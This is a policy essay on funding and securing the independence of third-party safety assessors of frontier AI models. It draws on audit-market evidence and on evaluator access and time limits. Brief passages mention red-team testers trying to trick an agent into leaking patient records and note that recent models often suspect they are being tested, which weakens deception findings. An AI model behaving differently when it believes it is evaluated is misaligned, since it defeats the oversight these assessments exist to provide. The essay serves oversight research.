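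The main objection is that the certificate may lead companies to take less care. Suppose Larkfield could halve the chance of harm by installing better safeguards for $8 million a year. Without the certificate, the safeguards would save it $10 million in expected damages, so it would install them. With the certificate, they would save only $5 million, so it would not. The public would be safer only if the verifier required those safeguards or equally good ones, and Larkfield would look for a verifier that didn't. Even OpenAI, which might benefit from such protection, says that liability law should not provide blanket safe harbours for severe harms.

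California removed most of the legal benefit of being audited before passing the law. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit that follows one of the standards identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Judges and juries can therefore consider how good the audit was, which gives developers some reason to choose a credible assessor. But a plaintiff might also use a report that lists faults the developer never fixed. Audits are voluntary under the law, so a developer that expects an unfavorable report may prefer not to have one.

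Connecticut is trying a similar arrangement on a small scale. It will approve up to five verifiers for a multi-year pilot, and companies that pass verification will gain some support for their side in civil lawsuits, according to Fathom. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The results should help show whether a modest legal advantage is enough to attract customers to the verifiers.

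### What an insurer would pay for

An insurer loses money when it believes a bad assessment, so it has more reason than most customers to demand a good one. Suppose a company sells a scheduling agent to hospitals, and its insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of a $20 million claim. The expected claim is $400,000 a year, and adding a quarter for expenses and profit makes the premium $500,000. If an assessment convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1%, the premium falls by $250,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much a year for the assessment.

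Insurers have used prices and coverage to encourage customers to reduce other risks. Tomei and colleagues describe how cyber insurers charge less to companies with good security and refuse cover to some with poor security. When commercial property insurers raised their prices in areas prone to natural disasters, owners responded with improvements such as new roofs.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built its business around this connection. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, and is meant to give insurers evidence for pricing. AIUC's joint service with the accountants' institute pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on controls such as those for security and privacy. For the scheduling agent, the accountant might check who can change the agent's instructions, while testers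 doing the quarterly AIUC-1 tests might try to trick the agent into revealing patient records. Many business customers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so AIUC does not have to persuade them to want an entirely new document.

The combination is promising for products like the scheduling agent, but less so for frontier models. An insurer cares about harm only up to the amount it might have to pay. Suppose Larkfield's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the expected claim is only $500,000. Safeguards that halved the risk would save the public an expected $25 million a year but reduce the expected claim by only $250,000, so the premium would reflect 1% of the benefit.

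Insurers also need to know how often AI systems cause losses, and new systems have little history. Many companies may use the same underlying model, so one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers could pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs. But investors would also need a way to estimate the risk.

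The Partnership on AI doubts that insurance can quickly raise demand for assurance. It calls insurance "not a ready-made lever" and expects it to deal mainly with legal liability. A developer that no court would hold responsible has little to insure. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that premium discounts will need strong liability laws behind them. Insurance therefore conflicts with the protection that Fathom's early proposals offered, because a certificate that keeps Larkfield out of court also reduces its need for a policy.

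Experts disagree about whether liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt it. A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that they will, but concedes that outside verification might become a formality. The case for insurance is fairly good for ordinary business uses of AI, but for catastrophes, better data will not fix the problem that policies limit what they pay.

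### Paying into a common pot

Developers could pay for assessments together and let somebody else hire the assessors. Tech Policy Press compares this with the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The comparison slightly overstates AI developers' incentive to do the same, because a brewer wanted inspections partly to protect his own brewery, whereas much of the damage from a misused model would fall on strangers.

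Under the proposed AI Assessment Fund, each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, this comes to about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum requirements for assessors, and select and pay them. It would also replace the assessor at each company after a set period and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

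Six companies would contribute at least $60 million under this formula, far more than six AAL-2 audits would cost. The fund could spend the rest on developing methods for the higher levels of assurance. By comparison, the AMC in the worked example cost taxpayers $10 million over five years and supported one assessor. With a pool, the companies that create the risk also pay for the assessments, and an assessor can criticise Larkfield without worrying that Larkfield will withhold its fee.

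But a company can refuse to join a voluntary fund, or leave after a critical report. An AMC irrevocably commits its money before the first audit, whereas the pool depends on next year's contributions. The formula also has a loophole for companies that rent computing from a cloud provider. They record most of that cost as an operating expense, so they might pay much less than rivals that build their own data centres. And rotation works well only if there are enough assessors. With three in the market, each new one would spend months learning systems that its predecessor already understood.

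A public body could run the pool instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would give new auditors a steadier income, and neutral assignment would help a good new firm get its first client without a sales department.

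The Federation's memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors. Political pressure could also affect the clearinghouse. An official who assigns auditors could send a hostile one to a company the president dislikes and a lenient one to a company he favours. Assigning qualified auditors by lottery would make this harder. The fees are also optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or a purchasing condition led them to take part.

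### An early commitment and a later duty

| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Speed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Government or donors, together with developers | The developer, unless the fund assigns one | A year or more to design | Developers do not buy or refuse access |
| Legal duty | Developers | Usually the developer | Slow to pass, then immediate | Demand for the cheapest pass, or too few assessors |
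| Procurement condition | Sellers, who may raise their prices | The seller or the agency | Fast, often without a new law | Misses developers that do not want the business |
| Licensed private regulators | Developers | The developer, from a licensed list | Slow; the state must first build a licensing body | Weak oversight, and disasters too rare to judge by |
| Legal protection | Developers, and victims who receive less compensation | The developer, from an approved list | Needs a new law | The certificate replaces care |
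| Insurance | Policyholders | The insurer can insist on one it trusts | Slow; insurers need data on claims | Ignores harm beyond what the policy pays |
| Pooled fund | Developers | The fund | Fast, if companies agree | Companies can leave |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Needs a new public body | Companies stay out, or politics affects assignments |

An AMC and a legal duty largely offset each other's weaknesses. This supports the sequence Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed for Britain, which starts with public money and adds mandatory standards later.

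The combination could also be cheaper. In the worked example, the assessor has to recover $20 million from four audits a year for five years, each costing it $1 million to carry out. Suppose a duty takes effect at the start of the third year. For the first eight audits, developers pay $1.5 million each and the government adds $0.5 million. For the next 12, developers have to buy and pay the full $2 million:

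8 × (1.5 + 0.5 − 1) + 12 × (2 − 1) = 20

The assessor recovers its $20 million, and the government spends $4 million instead of $10 million. If the duty never took effect and developers kept paying $1.5 million per audit, the assessor would be $6 million short. The contract could prevent this by continuing the top-up until the duty took effect. The government would then pay another $0.5 million for each audit sold during the delay, up to the original total of $10 million.

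The sponsor would still have to persuade developers to admit auditors in the first two years. A procurement condition could help with developers that sell to the government. The law could also reward developers that volunteer by counting an early audit towards their first year under the duty. Lawmakers could learn from those early audits which requirements work in practice and write them into the duty, along with assignment by a clearinghouse and re-checks by a second team.

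A firm date for mandatory assessment might attract investment without any subsidy. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government announce in advance when it will license assessors and when developers must hire one, and they expect investors and donors to respond. If investors believed those dates, an AMC would add little. Investors in the United States have reason to doubt them, because Congress repeatedly debated audits over the past year and passed nothing. This uncertainty increases an assessor's need for a contract that pays even if the law is late.

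The law should also take effect only once there is more than one assessor, so that no single firm can dictate prices. The threshold could be three assessors that have passed a practical test. The law would also need a date on which it took effect however many had passed, because developers that wanted to avoid an audit would otherwise benefit from keeping assessors scarce.

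## What happens when assessors depend on the companies they assess?

Suppose the same assessor audits Larkfield every year at a profit of $0.5 million. It expects to keep this client for another five years, so the relationship is worth $2.5 million. This year it finds a safety filter switched off for three customers. If reporting this plainly makes Larkfield 40 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, an honest report costs the assessor an expected $1 million, twice its profit on the audit. The hospitals that rely on the report cover none of that loss. Because assurance is a credence good, they also can't tell whether a clean report means the assessor found no problems or was afraid to report them.

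This is the main objection to the auditee-pays arrangement, in which a company chooses and pays its own assessor. The usual reply is that an assessor has a reputation to protect. If it became known for leniency, nobody would believe its reports and Larkfield would stop buying them. Both arguments are plausible in theory, and economists have tested them in industries where somebody can check the assessor's work.

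### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator's help, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

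Factories, auditors and officials had all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories also reported paying about $480 for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The auditor who wrote for Federal News Network fears this kind of undercutting in AI.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

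- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover honest work and leave a small margin.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

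Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories under the usual system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found:

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to the colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the factory had neither chosen nor paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme do not explain the difference. Some false reporting continued under the reform. Auditors placed 39% of their readings for airborne particles just below the limit, compared with only 14% of the colleges' readings.

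The reformed factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this gap comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator acted against them most often. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

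Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They do have some evidence on pay for accuracy, because reported pollution at factories under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid that way. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If fees had risen without repeat readings, an auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. If factories had kept choosing their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won business. Random assignment would not have helped much if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

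This is the best evidence available on the auditee-pays problem, because factories were randomly assigned to the reform and someone independently measured the true values. But it comes from one industry over two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the colleges. Re-checking is also harder in AI assurance. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, whereas a second assessor who finds no deception in Larkfield's model may have missed it in the same way as the first.

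### Car inspections in New York

An AMC is supposed to bring more assessors into the market. More sellers usually means better service, but here the customer may want a worse inspection. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem using 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most stations also repaired cars, which was far more profitable than testing. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and when owners left, the station lost their repair business too.

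On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's make, model, age and mileage. Because only 7% of cars failed, this increase means that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor raised the pass rate by about three times as much, and the rate kept rising until a station had five or six competitors.

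The researchers could not observe cheating directly, so they looked for patterns that only leniency would explain. Some stations tested only vehicles belonging to their own organisation, such as a city or a power company. They had no customers to lose, and nearby competitors did not make them more lenient. Older cars were also easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the car's self-checks then need time to run again, and the rules allowed a car built before 2001 to pass with two of these checks incomplete and a newer car with only one. An extra competitor raised the older cars' pass rate by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

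New stations, 40% of which closed within a year, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. With no competitors nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost a percentage point lower than an established station's. By my arithmetic from Bennett and colleagues' estimates, a new station would become more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five competitors. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that entrants lead the race to the bottom.

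For an AMC, who chooses the assessor matters more than how many assessors there are. In the worked example, each additional assessor costs the fund another $20 million. If developers may pick whichever assessor they like, part of that money could pay for leniency. The stations without outside customers suggest that extra assessors don't cause this harm when the client can't leave. New assessors need particular protection, because one that has just spent $20 million and has only six possible clients has a strong reason to avoid annoying any of them. The finding about older cars is also useful for writing the specification. An auditor who copies engineering logs directly from Larkfield's systems has less room to be generous than one who accepts a summary.

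### Credit ratings and Enron

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and investors read the ratings for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business for decades. Between 1997 and 2007, their competitor Fitch increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth to about a third. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly.

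The two older agencies gave higher and less informative ratings where Fitch had a larger share. In one of the paper's estimates, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ratings when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every bond that Fitch rated, so issuers were not simply dropping the stricter agency. One explanation is that competition reduced the older agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. The same could happen under an advance market commitment, because three assessors sharing a fixed fund would each have less to lose from being caught than a single assessor receiving all of it would.

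This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because Fitch's share of each industry was not randomly assigned. Becker and Milbourn checked that Fitch's growth did not follow booms in borrowing or profits, and that company accounts predicted default just as well where its share was high. But Fitch may still have grown fastest in industries that differed in unobserved ways, a problem that *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) examines. The effect of competition may also depend on which agency gains share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller rival, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

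Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared how a rating agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

In the best-known failure in financial auditing, Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

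In 2002, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new non-profit overseer, which decides who may audit, investigates complaints and imposes fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the commission had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront.

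None of these reforms stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which anyone but the audited party hired the auditor. They have since taken their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### How AI assessors depend on developers

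Nobody seems to have repeated a sample of frontier assessors' work to check whether they are lenient with developers, so the size of any bias is unknown. But developers can influence an assessor in several ways, including through fees.

Even an assessor that takes no money from developers needs access to their next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that this access depends on staying on good terms with the developers.

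A developer can also get a favourable report, without anyone distorting the truth, by choosing what the assessor examines. Outside assessments that use confidential information mostly test what a model can do or tends to do in a few areas, such as biology, cyberattacks and deception. Assessors seldom see how a company makes safety decisions, how it uses its models internally, or whether it would notice someone splitting a harmful task between several accounts. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Larkfield could commission an excellent test of its model's knowledge of pathogens without anyone discovering that it had switched off the filter for three customers.

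Legal requirements can also fail because they cover too little. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of harm and protect AI companies more than people.

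Developers negotiate a separate contract with each assessor, and these contracts often restrict what the assessor may disclose. If a report on Larkfield does not mention the filter, a hospital can't know whether the assessor found no problem with it, never checked it, or agreed not to disclose what it found.

Some assessors may also sell advice. An assessor that helped Larkfield design its filter would later be judging its own work, and might value the next design contract more than the audit. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR. The signatories want assessors who work inside frontier companies to have no other significant business with those companies, keep full editorial control and refuse any reward that depends on their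 findings.

People also move between assessors and the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI. Developers employ many of the other people who could do this work. An assessor who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that she can't yet sell, and an assessor may hope for a job at the company she is assessing.

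Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, does not deal with this. He imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says the standard's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an assessor can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is satire and does not show that any real assessor has behaved this way, but it identifies conflicts that a sponsor could ask about, most of which would be easy to disclose.

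### What each remedy can and can't do

**Central payment** means that a fund, instead of the developer, pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, large business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising but do not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well each works. Whoever controls the fund can also put pressure on assessors, and a board of developers might prefer lenient reports.

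**Random assignment** prevents the developer from shopping for a lenient assessor. A body like the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes could run the lottery, but it would need enough assessors to choose from. Suppose three assessors can audit Larkfield's security. If one works for a competitor and another has just finished a long term with Larkfield, only one is left. The lottery would also have to match specialists to the work, since a biosecurity laboratory would be poorly suited to checking server logs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's systems.

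**Rotation** limits how long an assessor can depend on one client. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the pollution limit. Factories also chose the next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Rotation seems to help little unless someone other than the company being assessed chooses the next assessor.

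**A ban on consulting** would have removed Andersen's second income from Enron, but Andersen would still have collected its audit fee. A ban may also hurt small assessors that rely on advisory work between audits. It should allow an auditor who finds a filter switched off to explain how to switch it on. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and assessors in either direction. Because the profession is so small, barring these people from assessing their former employer would be more workable than barring them from assessing anyone.

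**Re-checks** work best when an assessor does a lot of audits. An auditor in Gujarat who invented readings on ten visits, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, had an 89% chance of being re-checked at least once. At the same rate, an assessor that carried out four careless audits of frontier developers in a year would face only a 59% chance. The sponsor would have to re-check a larger share of audits or impose a larger penalty. It would also need re-checks done by teams that don't hope to win the first team's clients, like the engineering colleges that did them in Gujarat.

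**Publication** lets outsiders criticise an assessor's methods and compare its reports. Some details have to stay secret, because a published test can end up in a model's training data and a published weakness can help an attacker. The terms of the engagement are much less sensitive. Without giving away a trade secret, Larkfield could reveal who chose the tests, what the assessor could not see and whether the company could remove anything from the report.

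**Liability** would make an assessor pay for harm that its carelessness allowed, but an assessor with $5 million can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $10 million or $10 billion. The Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that assessors carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers are ready to sell it. An insurer would then have a reason to check how carefully the assessor worked. The Partnership also wants professional bodies to review assessors' work, publish disciplinary decisions and consider requiring members to let overseers see client information. That access could stop assessors from using confidentiality clauses to hide bad work from the people responsible for discipline.

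### What an AMC's buyer could put in the contract

The sponsor of an AMC could write a version of every remedy into the contract, though each one depends partly on somebody else:

| Remedy | Possible contract term | What the sponsor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Central payment | The developer pays its share into the fund, and the fund pays the assessor | Developers willing to buy on those terms |
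| Random assignment | No top-up unless the fund assigned the assessor | Several qualified assessors in each specialism |
| Rotation | No top-up after a set number of years with one developer | A replacement that can learn the systems |
| Ban on consulting | No other business with the developer for a period before and after the audit; disclosure of shares and job offers | Honest disclosure, and checks on it |
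| Re-checks | Part of the payment withheld until a second team has had a chance to repeat the work | The developer's consent to admit a second team |
| Publication | A minimum scope, a public summary and publication of the terms | Agreement on what must stay secret |
| Liability | Loss of withheld payments after a serious failure | Laws and courts for harm to outsiders |

Central payment, assignment and re-checks should come first, because the Gujarat evidence supports them as a package. In the worked example, adding a top-up without changing who chooses the assessor would leave the assessor dependent on the developer for $1.5 million of its $2 million income and all of its future work.

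These terms bind an assessor much more tightly than they bind Larkfield, which can turn down the subsidised audit and hire its own assessor for the full $2 million, only $0.5 million more than the subsidised price. If a strict audit had a 10% chance of delaying a launch worth $50 million, Larkfield would expect to save $5 million by avoiding it. A top-up of this size would not persuade such a company to accept an assessor it had not chosen, so the sponsor would need a law or a purchasing condition to enforce the assignment.

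## Which safety questions can private assessors answer, and which need a public body?

Suppose Larkfield accepts an assessor it did not choose, and an independent fund pays the fee. The assessor has little reason to be lenient, but it may still be unable to find out whether Larkfield's model is safe. Larkfield may give it too little access or time, and for some dangers nobody has a test that works. The assessor may also learn something important that it has no right to publish. These limits affect some safety questions far more than others, so they are a reasonable guide to which questions a government can leave to the market.

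### What the assessor can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, based on how far a developer opens up to an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are a separate scale for how much confidence the finished audit gives.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | When it might be enough |
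|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | A list of safeguards, the topics covered in training, yes-or-no statements about internal tests | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal signals, and retrain the model on the evaluator's own data | How the developer ran its tests, and how well its filters perform | A large jump in ability |
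| AL3, white-box | Also read and change the model's whole internal state, and examine its filters separately | Full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The European code of practice requires "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues believe that their three levels of access correspond to the code's three standards, which run from "best practice" through "the state of the art" to "more innovative" processes.

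An ordinary customer has less access than even AL1 provides. If Larkfield's model refuses a customer's request to plan a break-in, the customer can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. This matters because an attacker might later get past the filter, or steal the model and run it without one. To measure the skill, an assessor needs a version that Larkfield has not trained to refuse, with the filters off. That version would also be very useful to a criminal, so Larkfield will want to know how well the assessor guards it.

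Grey-box access helps assessors study rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in every 10,000 attempts. If an assessor can only send requests, and sends this one 1,000 times, it has a 90% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer. A million such requests from the public would produce about 100 dangerous answers. With grey-box access to the model's probabilities, the assessor could calculate how likely the answer was without waiting for it to appear, as long as it knew which answer to look for. White-box access also lets the assessor search the model's internal state for signs of lying, or alter that state to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

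An assessor would need Larkfield's records to learn that the company had switched off a filter for three customers, because even full access to the model would not reveal it. The assessor also needs to know what software surrounds the model, because tools and instructions can change what the same model achieves.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An outsider can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, and an assessor that works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can probably manage these risks, such as keeping the model on the developer's own servers and giving assessors accounts that expire. They also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the risks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessment. That argument is weak because most of the access companies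 have volunteered is shallow.

Some private assessors take secrecy seriously. METR (2026) tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Yet METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service that wanted Larkfield's model might still choose to attack a small non-profit instead of Larkfield itself.

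### How long the assessor has

The European code treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less. UK AISI was one of them, so being a government body did not get it more time.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. They also collect less data. An assessor that can complete 20 runs a day on a simulated network finishes 100 in a working week and 400 in 20 business days. If the model never breaks in during 100 runs, the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that it succeeds in less than about 3% of attempts. After 400 runs without a break-in, that limit falls to about 0.75%. Either result is consistent with a model that would break in several times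 if an attacker made 1,000 attempts.

A longer assessment delays the release. Larkfield's engineers may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the assessor may end up with a thorough report on a version that nobody will use.

More time and access do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model may do well on Larkfield's network because it memorised similar puzzles in training, or badly because the testers gave it poor tools. Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, which weakens any pass result. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

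### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic invited METR to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, and gave it far more than a week to do so. The question matters because a company whose models help to build better models might advance faster than its safety measures. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is one of the best available examples of what voluntary access can and can't provide.

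From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, data on staffing and computing power, and employee surveys. They also interviewed roughly 15 people, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says METR got more access than it expected, but worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to try.

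Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Their main analysis, which used a score combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

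METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

The study also shows that an assessor could easily measure the wrong thing. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for them to run, and may learn nothing from them. An assessor with less access might have had only the polls to report.

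Readers of the published assessment can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public therefore knows roughly where evidence is missing but has to trust METR about what it contained, "much more than would be ideal", as METR wrote in a passage Brinsa quotes.

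Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. It described the material as confidential information that could help other developers accelerate, and if METR is right about the pace, publishing it could make the problem worse. But the material is also commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August public risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version that METR read, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The public report would have been more informative if it had said "roughly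 two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

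### What voluntary access is worth

An assessor that depends on a developer for access may be afraid to criticise it. METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence that this need not happen. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. By October it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

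METR had unusual freedom, however, because it accepts no payment for its assessments, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A commercial assessor might have written a gentler review in May.

The company also had its own reasons to be open. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and withdrawing would have been awkward after its chief executive called on the industry to slow down, a month into the study. A developer without such pressures could refuse to take part, and nobody would learn what METR might have found. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside frontier companies in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, those companies redacted nothing important to its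 conclusions. Redactions on the scale of the November assessment are therefore not inevitable, but the pilot covered a different subject, and data on how to speed up research may be more valuable to competitors.

Voluntary access can produce a serious investigation, but the developer decides whether it happens and how much of the evidence others see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts the redactions as a condition of having it. He also endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material. Congress could then read the evidence without publishing it, which would answer Anthropic's stated objection. METR cannot subpoena a developer, and an AMC could not give it that power.

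### When a favourable report does harm

An honest, informative test can still make the public less safe if people relax their precautions too much when a model passes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage if released without safeguards. Larkfield has a filter that prevents 80% of the damage but annoys its customers. An assessor's test fails 60% of dangerous models and no safe ones, and Larkfield cancels the release of any model that fails.

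| What Larkfield does | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Damage if it does | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test and keeps the filter | 20% | $200 million | $40 million |
| Tests the model and keeps the filter after a pass | 8% | $200 million | $16 million |
| Tests the model and removes the filter after a pass | 8% | $1 billion | $80 million |

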